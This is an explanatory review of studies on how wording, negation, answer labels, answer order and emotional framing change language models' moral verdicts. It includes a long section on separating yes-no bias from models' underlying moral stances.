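The number ending in "B" is each model's size in billions of weights. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model gave fewer double "no" answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the fewest, but it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models because it often said "yes" twice.

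These rates combine omission bias with yes-no bias, because "no" always means doing nothing in this test. They also come from unusually difficult dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the scenarios on which at least two of them consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate of double "no" was about 30% on those scenarios and about 12% on a sample of the rest.

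### Adding a "not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether models keep the same view when a proposal becomes a prohibition. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal was either that he should rob the store or that he should not. Each model saw each version 30 times. A response counted as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not".

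Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each, endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time when the question used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for eight US commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fell from 37% to 21% for four models from Chinese developers. Answers to some individual dilemmas changed more than these averages. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%, meaning they almost always disagreed that the man should not rob the store.

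The small models rejected 77% of the "should not" proposals and 76% of the "should" proposals, so the word "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. The 77% figure therefore does not show that they favoured robbery and similar acts in three-quarters of cases. Elkins and Chun take the similar rates as a sign that the models failed to process the negation, but a general habit of disagreeing, like the double "no" in the roommate example, would produce the same totals.

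Disagreeing with both proposals can be coherent if an act is permissible but not required. However, trained annotators found this view in only one of the 198 responses they read. They also found that the agree-or-disagree count exaggerated support for the actions. Of 102 responses counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong.

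Using the annotators' labels, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". This fall is much smaller than the small models' rise from 24% to 77%. The estimate uses few responses and combines models that moved in different directions, but it suggests that the wording affected the one-word verdict more than the view in the explanation. The models also had to give their verdict before their explanation, so they had little chance to work through the case first.

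Some of the largest swings came from longer proposals, such as the proposal that the repairman should "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". The small models disagreed with these proposals every time, which counted as 100% endorsement of the action. Elkins and Chun caution against attributing this result to negation alone, because the longer proposals also mention a goal and add a condition. Someone could reject the proposal about the repairman because abandoning the daughter sounds callous, without thinking that robbery is right.

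Random inconsistency does not explain the changes in judgment. Elkins and Chun set seven of the models to always choose the most probable token, and the sensitivity to wording did not fall. All 16 models varied more across wordings than chance would produce. Average endorsement varied by about 18 percentage points between wordings for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but by 71 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures include the longer proposals, so they measure sensitivity to framing in general.

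### Changing the labels or the order

Oh and Demberg tested the effect of relabelling with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one of two groups will die. They first repeated an experiment by Takemoto, using 50,000 dilemmas and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The model chose "Case 1" over "Case 2" in 53% of its valid answers.

When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. When they swapped the original labels so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever that option contained.

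These edits also changed the values the model seemed to hold. In the original format, its choices favoured larger groups over smaller, older people over younger, and passengers over pedestrians. When the options were labelled with letters, nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. Anyone who tested only one format would have reported a detailed set of moral preferences that did not hold in the other.

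Uneven data can make this problem worse. Suppose a model always picks "Case 1", and Case 1 spares the younger group in 60% of the dilemmas. The model will seem to favour the young, although age plays no part in its choices. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's method had distributed the characters' attributes unevenly between the two labels. After they balanced the data, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions. Accuracy stayed high across wordings when the cases were not dilemmas, so the instability may mostly affect hard cases.

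### Adding feelings or arguments

Other experiments add details to a case, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added the narrator's feelings. In one case, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7.

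The study used 4,678 everyday situations on which people's moral views differ. Positive emotions raised the average rating for six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it for five. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, changed the most. Its average rating rose 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell 1.15 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose only 0.12 and fell only 0.24.

A change in rating is not always an inconsistency, because feelings can be relevant to a moral judgment. Remorse, for example, suggests that the narrator recognises having done something wrong. The models tended to rate acts as more acceptable when the narrator expressed remorse, even though remorse is a negative emotion.

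The changes in judgment that Saim and Jiang found on a different dataset are harder to defend. Its cases come in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because they cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims, which gave little reason to rank them differently. But with negative emotions, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's finding that emotion can reverse up to 20% of binary moral judgments is based on the Llama result.

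In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) added arguments to the prompts to test whether models are consistent within a single ethical theory. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three approaches (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism, and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express). They gave the prompts to three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then translated the replies into formal logic and compared them in pairs. They report contradiction rates of up to 78%, which is the rate for one scenario with duty-based arguments, where seven of nine pairs contradicted each other. Over the whole experiment, the results add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

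In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In one prompt, the researchers described the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful and asked whether it was morally correct. In another, they described telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule and asked whether that was morally correct. The two prompts therefore contain opposing arguments and are about opposite acts.

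Llama answered both prompts cautiously, and in both replies a comforting lie could be justified. Nokhiz and colleagues treated the replies as inconsistent because the right choice depended on motives and consequences in one, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Few people would call that difference a moral contradiction, so these models probably gave incompatible advice less than 78% of the time. The figure is also weak evidence about larger models.

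### Evidence of stable preferences

A model whose answers change with the wording may still be consistent when the wording stays the same. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested this with a method economists use to study consumers. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot be following a single ranking. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. If a set of choices satisfies the axiom, some utility function can explain them all.

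Seror gave 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 sets of answers, each with a score from 0 to 5 for all five questions. The trade-offs changed from round to round. In one round, agreeing more with using personal data might require agreeing less with withholding the truth. Seror then compared the consistency of each model's choices with that of random choices from the same sets.

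Seven of the 39 models passed the test, meaning they were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. About two would have passed if all the models had chosen at random, so the result suggests some real structure in their choices. But a model could also pass without weighing any moral consideration, by always choosing the set nearest the middle. Seror estimates that the ideal answers of the seven models were mostly between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral score of 2.5. Seror also kept the form of the prompts fixed, so a model could pass and still reverse its answers when somebody rewords the questions.

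Averaging over several wordings gives better evidence of a model's stable tendencies than using a single wording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put each dilemma to 22 models in three question formats and both answer orders, repeated each combination ten times, and combined each model's 60 answers per dilemma. On this measure, 19 of the 22 models usually favoured keeping a moral rule over breaking it.

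The researchers then added morally relevant details, for instance by making the hostages in one dilemma members of the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strongly a model had initially favoured the rule. Models that answered at random would not show such a regular pattern, so the models seem to have moral tendencies that a single question in a single format measures badly.

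### Which effects do people share?

People also show omission bias, but less strongly than the models. This similarity may not extend to everyday life, because PsyPost reports that the models showed a strong omission bias in dilemmas adapted from Reddit but people did not.

People also respond to morally relevant details, but they weigh them differently from most of the models. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas. Making the affected person a relative or someone else close raised respondents' willingness to break a rule by about 12 percentage points, and spelling out the good consequences raised it by about 8. Most of the models responded more to the consequences than to the relationship.

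The yes-no bias seems the most likely to be specific to models, because Cheung and colleagues asked hundreds of people the same questions and found little of it. Sensitivity to labels may also be specific to models. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and scrambled letters in survey questions changed models' answers, although such changes have little effect on people.

The evidence on emotional wording is less clear. Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the situations, and only one showed the pattern most common in the models. On average, the four people's ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. Four raters are too few to show that people in general lack the effect. There is no human comparison for negation, because Elkins and Chun had people classify the models' responses but not answer the dilemmas themselves. People forced to give an immediate one-word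 verdict might also reject both "should" and "should not".

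## When does a change of wording justify a change of judgment?

A doctor can say that 80% of patients survive at least five years after a treatment, or that 20% die within five years. Each statement follows from the other, yet people are more willing to accept the treatment when they hear about survival. Psychologists have usually treated this as irrational, but Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that it may be reasonable, because the doctor's choice of words is itself evidence. If the wording of a moral question is also evidence, some framing effects in language models may be reasonable responses to it.

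### Wording as evidence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie introduced a second notion, information equivalence, which holds when a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of one description over the other. They think rationality requires equal treatment only when descriptions are equivalent in both senses. For example, a patient may learn something from whether her doctor says "80% survive" or "20% die", because doctors who choose different wordings may have different beliefs.

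Suppose a speaker chooses between wordings A and B, and C is a condition that matters to the listener, such as the treatment being better than the usual one. Suppose also that speakers choose A more often when C is true:

P(says A | C) > P(says A | not C)

Hearing A then multiplies the odds of C by the first probability divided by the second, which is more than 1. Speakers who don't say A say B, so B is less common when C is true, and hearing B lowers the odds. It follows that:

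P(C | says A) > P(C | says B)

Speakers do seem to choose their words this way. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants read about either a very strong or a very weak research team and then reported its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was strong. So it makes sense that people in another study gave more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50".

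McKenzie and colleagues accept this defence only when whatever leads speakers to choose a wording also justifies the listener's response to it. They don't think anyone has shown this for the best-known framing problem, where people choose between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a gamble with the same expected result. People choose the gamble more often when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. But each version describes both options in the same terms, so it is hard to see why the wording would be evidence for the gamble.

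### Narrators who blame themselves

Moral questions often come from someone involved in the case, who decides what to mention and how to word it. In an invented example, 200 people write to a language model about quarrels, and half of them are at fault. Self-blaming language, such as "I feel like I messed up", appears in 40 of the 100 letters from people at fault and 20 of the 100 from people who are not. Of the 60 writers who blame themselves, 40 are at fault, so self-blaming language raises the probability of fault from one half to two thirds. Of the 140 who don't, 60 are at fault, so its absence lowers the probability to about 43%.

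The effect of self-blame on a verdict depends on the rest of the letter. If the probability of fault is 5% based on the other details, self-blame raises it only to about 9.5%. A model that blames narrators whenever fault is more likely than not should change its verdict only if the probability was between one third and one half beforehand. Such wording should therefore change verdicts mainly in close cases.

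The doubling also has to hold among narrators who report the same events. If people at fault blame themselves more only because they describe worse behaviour, a model that has read the description has already used that evidence. Self-blame adds evidence if it hints at facts the letter leaves out, such as how loudly the narrator shouted.

### Rewording 2,939 Reddit dilemmas

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how models respond to such details. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in 11 ways, grouped into three families. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or asked for more information.

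| Family | Example of a change | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | Adding a sentence about warm weather | 7.5% |
| Point of view | Replacing "I" with "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |

When the models judged the original posts repeatedly, they disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. The surface edits therefore changed few judgments beyond what this random variation would produce. It is sensible to ignore such edits, since details like the weather have no bearing on who was at fault. But in 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgment stayed the same under the surface edits and flipped when the point of view changed.

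A change of viewpoint can carry information. A narrator who writes "I" has a stake in the verdict and may leave out awkward facts, whereas a report about "the main person" could come from a neutral observer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing a story's viewpoint can subtly change how much agency or intention it implies.

However, most of the effect may have little to do with viewpoint. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two point-of-view versions kept the first person and mainly removed the Reddit language. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This version changed 21.3% of verdicts, not far below the 27.3% for the third-person version. Both versions also used different answer labels from the original, and the first-person version had a different question. These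 differences may explain some of the changed verdicts, including some behind the 37.9% figure.

In the persuasion edits, sentences that counted against the narrator tended to increase blame. The most effective kind, which reported that other people thought the narrator was wrong, raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Sentences in which narrators defended themselves backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

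In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to do so. When the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced that question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. Chance is a less likely explanation. Most narrators were initially judged free of blame, so random changes would tend to add blame, but the surface edits produced roughly balanced changes.

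Information leakage could explain both halves of the asymmetry. Suppose that 30% of narrators at fault insist on their innocence, compared with 20% of the others. Insisting would then raise the probability of fault from 50% to 60%. But if the models had instead cleared narrators who defended themselves, assuming the opposite rates would have explained that too. The explanation therefore needs evidence of how narrators at fault write, which this experiment was not designed to provide. Researchers would need a source on who was at fault other than Reddit's verdicts, such as the other party's version of events, because the commenters read the same self-blaming words and may have reacted to them.

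The persuasion edits also changed more than tone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told Gemini to remove or replace statements that contradicted the new sentence, and in one post it removed "I felt bad for blowing up" when it added the self-justification. Saim and Jiang found that models tend to judge acts more leniently when the narrator shows remorse, so the missing remorse may explain some of the backfiring.

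Gemini added these sentences regardless of what the narrator had done, so they contained no real evidence about fault, but the models had no way to know this. McKenzie and colleagues compare framing experiments to visual illusions, in which people misjudge a flat drawing because their visual system uses cues that work well in a three-dimensional world. Similarly, a model that gave self-blame the right weight in genuine letters would sometimes misjudge fault in this experiment.

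### Changes that carry no relevant information

Other changes cannot be explained this way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 100 unedited posts and moved the instructions for judging them from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put general instructions. This changed 22.5% of verdicts overall and 39% of GPT-4.1's, although the stories stayed the same. The answer-label effects that Oh and Demberg found are just as hard to justify.

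The roommate pair is less clear. Someone who asks "Should I leave the call?" or "Should I stay?" may have doubts about the option they name, and a listener who gave those doubts enough weight could answer "no" to both questions. But the doubts would have to outweigh everything else in the description, and they should influence human listeners too. Participants in Cheung and colleagues' experiments showed little yes-no bias, so the wording probably doesn't carry that much information.

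Models may not draw the same inferences from wording as people do. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Human and model ratings then agreed significantly less, and the size of the drop varied by model.

### When values don't settle the question

McKenzie and colleagues also defend some framing effects in which the wording conveys no information. They argue that a rational person need not have a preference between every two options. They use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student choosing between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If the student's values do not rank these options, neither choice is an error, even if a different description would have led him to the other one. He isn't indifferent, because then any small advantage, such as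 slightly better army pay, would decide the matter.

This could explain why some verdicts were less stable than others. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, verdicts that blamed both parties or neither changed much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other party. Rewording also had more effect on posts where a model's answers already varied from run to run. But any small disturbance has the most effect in close cases, so merely noisy models would show the same pattern.

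Incomplete values do not justify a confident verdict either. If neither leaving the call nor staying on it is better, a good adviser would say that both are acceptable instead of answering "no" to both. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also warn that verdicts that depend on presentation may unfairly favour people who are better at telling their side of the story.

### The case for reasonable inconsistency

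Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency in models is sometimes both justified and desirable. They want consistency to remain the default, with departures allowed only when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify them and those reasons are transparent.

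Researchers use "consistency" to mean different things, and several of these meanings allow plausible exceptions. *SaGE* (2024), a benchmark for moral consistency, tests whether models give consistent answers to questions with the same meaning. But even close paraphrases can suggest different facts. Someone who asks about "putting down" a dog probably has a sick or elderly animal, while someone who asks about "killing" a dog may not.

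Nokhiz and colleagues looked for consistency within a single ethical theory. In reply to two utilitarian prompts, a model first called equal distribution among branches an obligation, then allowed an organisation to favour its busiest branches. The prompts stressed different benefits, and a utilitarian should change a recommendation when the expected benefits change, so the model's mistake was to present equal distribution as a strict obligation.

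A third kind concerns a model's views on a contested topic. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* reports that models were more consistent on women's rights than on abortion. Jared Moore, one of the researchers, suggested that inconsistency can indicate a lack of bias if it reflects a range of ideas. This is more convincing when applied to a model's answers as a whole than to any single answer. A person who sees only one answer would be better served if it explained the disagreement.

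Queloz (2025) gives a more general reason to expect exceptions. Truths about the physical world fit together, so a model can use some of them to work out others, but values may conflict in ways that no consistent system can remove. Queloz concludes that people should rely less on models to deliberate for them about what to do. This is more cautious than concluding that models may acceptably be inconsistent.

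Stenseke and colleagues call recent benchmarks misguided and potentially counterproductive because they treat consistency as always good. They recommend evaluating the process behind a judgment and allowing for a plurality of values. *SaGE* supports part of their criticism. It found that accuracy and consistency were not directly related, which means a model can be consistently wrong.

There is a serious objection to relaxing the norm. *VAL-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, warns that inconsistent models can make people's beliefs depend on how they phrase a question instead of on the evidence. Most users see the answer to only one phrasing, so they can't notice the problem. Relaxing the norm could also make models harder to evaluate. *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people often agree about which answers are consistent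 even when they disagree about which are right. Consistency tests lose some of that advantage if every inconsistency might be justified.

The transparency condition is a partial reply. Suppose a model tells a narrator, "I think you were wrong, partly because your friends think so." The narrator can answer that the friends heard only half the story. Evaluators can also check whether the model's stated reason applies equally to the original wording, often without deciding who was at fault.

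The verdicts about the tea fail this check. Claude 3.7 called the man "paternalistic" and said he was "overstepping boundaries", but he had behaved exactly the same way in the original post, where most of the models blamed nobody. The explanation doesn't mention his new confidence, the only thing that had changed, so it gives no reason for the new verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think explanations like this are better understood as rationalizations of a verdict than as evidence of how the model reached it. If so, a model could appear to meet the transparency condition without revealing what influenced it.

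### A test for any rewording

A change of wording justifies a change of judgment when it adds or removes information that is relevant to the moral question.

| Change of wording | Information it adds | Does it bear on who was at fault, or what to do? |
|---|---|---|
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | The behaviour is part of a pattern | Yes |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Other people disapprove | Yes, especially if they know the whole story |
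| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | The narrator is confident | Only if confidence is a sign of fault or innocence |
| "The main person" instead of "I" | The writer may be an outsider | Perhaps, if the narrator's honesty is in doubt |
| "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?" | Which option the person has in mind | Very little, if the facts are the same |
| "(A)" instead of "Case 1" | Nothing about the case | No |

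If the information bears on the question, the judgment should move in the direction the information supports, and only as far as its strength warrants. A friend's disapproval might change the judgment in a close case, but it shouldn't lead a model to blame a narrator for a quarrel that the other person clearly started.

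## Does rewording change a model's moral view or only its answer?

When a model says "no" to leaving the call and "no" to staying on it, the rewording may have changed how much the model favours leaving. Or the model may have favoured the same option both times, and one of its answers didn't reflect that. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities. The revised version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers more models and changes one of the main conclusions.

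### Three reasons to answer "no"

Suppose someone asks a model, "Do you approve of leaving the call? Answer yes or no." The model could answer "no" because it tends to choose answers that reject the proposal, the word "no" itself, or the last option in the instruction.

Replacing "approve" with "oppose" reverses what each answer means for the roommate. If a model still says "no", something other than a view about the call is probably influencing it. The model may tend to reject whatever a question proposes, prefer the word "no", or prefer the last option. The second question can't show which of these matters because "no" fits all three, and repeating the same two questions a thousand times wouldn't change that.

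Changing the instruction does help. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer, whether the question says "approve" or "oppose".

| Instruction | Model that picks the last option | Model that picks the word "no" | Model that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer yes or no" | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| "Answer no or yes" | "yes" | "no" | "no" |
| "Answer B for no or A for yes" | "A", meaning yes | Depends on its view | "B", meaning no |

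There is independent evidence that some models' "no" answers have little to do with disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned toward "no" whether that answer expressed agreement or disagreement. People, by contrast, tend to agree with survey items regardless of content.

### Measuring the stance without a yes or no

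To find out whether an answer misrepresents a model's view, researchers need a separate measure of that view. A model's stance is how far it favours one course of action over another once the effects of the answer format are cancelled out. Huang estimated stance from ratings. In one prompt, Huang asked how morally acceptable an action was, from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable").

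Ratings can be biased too, so Huang used 24 versions of the question. The versions varied in the length of the scale (0–10 or 0–100), which end meant "acceptable", and whether they asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. Half asked about the action and half about the alternative. A model's stance is its rating of the action minus its rating of the alternative, averaged across versions and expressed as a fraction of the scale. If a model rates leaving the call 7 out of 10 and staying on it 4 out of 10, its stance toward leaving is (7 − 4)/10 = +0.3. The subtraction cancels any tendency to rate everything highly, and averaging over both scale directions cancels any bias toward large numbers.

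Huang applied this to 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Each sets a moral rule against a better overall outcome. Stance runs from −1, which fully favours the rule, to +1, which fully favours the better outcome. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. It collected 1.35 million answers, including those to the yes-no and free-text questions. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer.

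The ratings were fairly stable. A configuration's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions of the question, on a 2-unit scale, while its stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 units. For the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between versions came from the change of version and about 10% from chance. Repeating one version many times would therefore have missed most of the instability, even if the average looked precise.

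On this measure, Gemini 3 Flash showed a real difference in moral view from other leading models in a dilemma called "Rwanda". Its stance was +0.99, while theirs averaged −0.67. It favoured the sacrifice whichever end of the scale meant "acceptable", defended that position in its explanations, and chose the same course when answering in its own words.

### Separating the word from its position

The next step uses yes-no questions. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour an action when "yes" is the answer that favours it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). A model that answers according to its view should have the same share both times. The bias is the difference:

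b = p₊ − p₋

A negative b is a bias toward "no". Here b is the yes-no bias defined earlier for the roommate pair, written in terms of the action instead of the answer. The average of p₊ and p₋ is a second estimate of the stance.

Huang measured b once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". A pull toward the word "no" affects both measurements in the same direction. A pull toward the last option makes "no" more common in the first and less common in the second. Adding and subtracting therefore separates them:

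word term = (b with "yes or no" + b with "no or yes") / 2

position term = (b with "yes or no" − b with "no or yes") / 2

In the usual "yes or no" format, the two terms add up to b. Huang calls this sum the apparent bias because it is what an ordinary test would find.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest apparent bias, −0.91, which means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". The word term was −0.70 and the position term was −0.21. Reversing the order would flip the sign of the position term and change the bias to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. The model would then answer "no" about three-quarters of the time on the same dilemmas.

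These figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less precise than they look because the calculation needs usable answers to all four combinations of verb and order, and Sonnet 4.5 gave them in only 43% of the planned sets. Most of the unusable answers came when "no" was printed first. The direction of the bias is almost certainly right, but the shares due to word and position could be somewhat different.

The order of "yes" and "no" in the instruction mattered even more for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the "approve" and "oppose" questions with pairs in the style of Cheung and colleagues, in which each question names a different course of action. Haiku without thinking gave compatible answers to only 6% of the pairs with the instruction "yes or no", but to 67% with "no or yes". A researcher using only one instruction could find Haiku's moral views almost entirely inconsistent or mostly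 consistent, depending on which one they chose.

### Replacing the words with letters

The word term still combines a preference for the word "yes" or "no" with a preference for affirming or rejecting, because "no" always expresses a rejection in a yes-no question. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Swapping the letters, the order and the verb gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Averaging over all eight cancels out any preference for a letter, a position or a course of action. If a model still affirms more often than it rejects, or the reverse, the difference is its verdict attachment.

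Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Its pull toward the letter "B" was 0.40, although this estimate rests on only 11 dilemmas. So its many "no" answers seem to come from a bias toward particular words and letters rather than a tendency to reject proposals.

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the opposite profile. Its apparent bias was only −0.08, so an ordinary yes-no test would have shown little bias. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time when it answered with letters. On average, it affirmed that it approved of an action about 57% of the time and that it opposed the same action about 85% of the time.

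The table shows results for eight models with reasoning off. The two Gemini models are missing because Huang tested them only with reasoning on. Negative numbers indicate a pull toward "no", the last option or rejecting.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
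| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

The four models with a large apparent bias had almost no verdict attachment, and the three with the most verdict attachment had a small apparent bias. The paper originally concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every leading model, but the revision withdrew that conclusion after newer models were tested. For Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, the result also held when numerals or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. For Sonnet 5, it held with numerals but not with the signs.

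But Luna's result depends heavily on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". When Huang used questions that each name a different course of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its apparent bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. This may be because "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone with mixed feelings about an action might affirm both, but it's harder to affirm both leaving a call and staying on it. Whatever the reason, Luna had a substantial bias with both kinds of question, but the form of the bias differed between them.

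### Why close cases change most

Averages over dilemmas can hide a bias, because a model with a strong view may give the same verdict in any format. Huang describes this with a model that has two parameters:

p = σ((stance ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of an answer that favours the action. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The plus sign applies when "yes" favours the action and the minus sign when "no" does. The model's susceptibility to the format is m, measured in units of stance, and s describes how gradually its answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other. When s is small, even a weak stance produces nearly unanimous answers.

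Suppose a model has a stance of 0.1, slightly in favour of the action, with m = 0.3 and s = 0.1. When "yes" favours the action, p = σ(0.4/0.1) = σ(4), or about 0.98. When "no" favours it, p = σ(−0.2/0.1) = σ(−2), or about 0.12. Endorsement falls from 98% to 12% with no change in stance. At a stance of 0.9, the model is just as susceptible, but the two probabilities are σ(12) and σ(6), both above 0.99, which are too close for the susceptibility to show.

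| Stance | s | p when "yes" favours the action | p when "no" favours it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

The last two rows show a less decisive model with the same susceptibility. Its answers change less in the close case, but the bias is still visible when its stance is strong.

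This makes a small apparent bias hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a susceptibility to the word "no" could easily have appeared, but none did. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small apparent bias is much weaker evidence of robustness. Even GPT-5.4 mini is robust only in a limited sense, because its verdict attachment was +0.22 when it answered with letters.

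Huang also distinguishes s from the randomness that developers set when a model samples its answers. All 23 configurations used the same sampling setting, but the estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Huang used ten new dilemmas to test whether the formula could predict new answers, not just fit existing ones. Haiku 4.5 first rated the dilemmas, and Huang then used the formula to predict the model's bias before anyone examined its yes-no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the predicted position term was −0.37, compared with observed values of −0.49 and −0.32. But reusing the position term from the old dilemmas, −0.33, would have given a more accurate prediction for that term. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for the position term. The formula explains well why close cases are vulnerable, but it doesn't yet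 reliably predict which ones will go wrong.

### Could the models simply be neutral?

A person with no view either way can coherently answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Forced choices can hide this neutrality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models about their preferences, with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra options. Depending on the model, they chose one of these in 48% to 100% of their answers.

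Neutrality doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers very well. A neutral model should also reject both proposals when it answers with letters, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't tend to. Neutrality also wouldn't lead a model to say "no" less often after "no or yes". GPT-5.4 mini was undecided about nearly as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, yet its word term was close to zero.

Huang also removed the answer options. One prompt read, "You must decide. What would you do?", and the model had to name a single course of action in its own words. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other or committing to neither.

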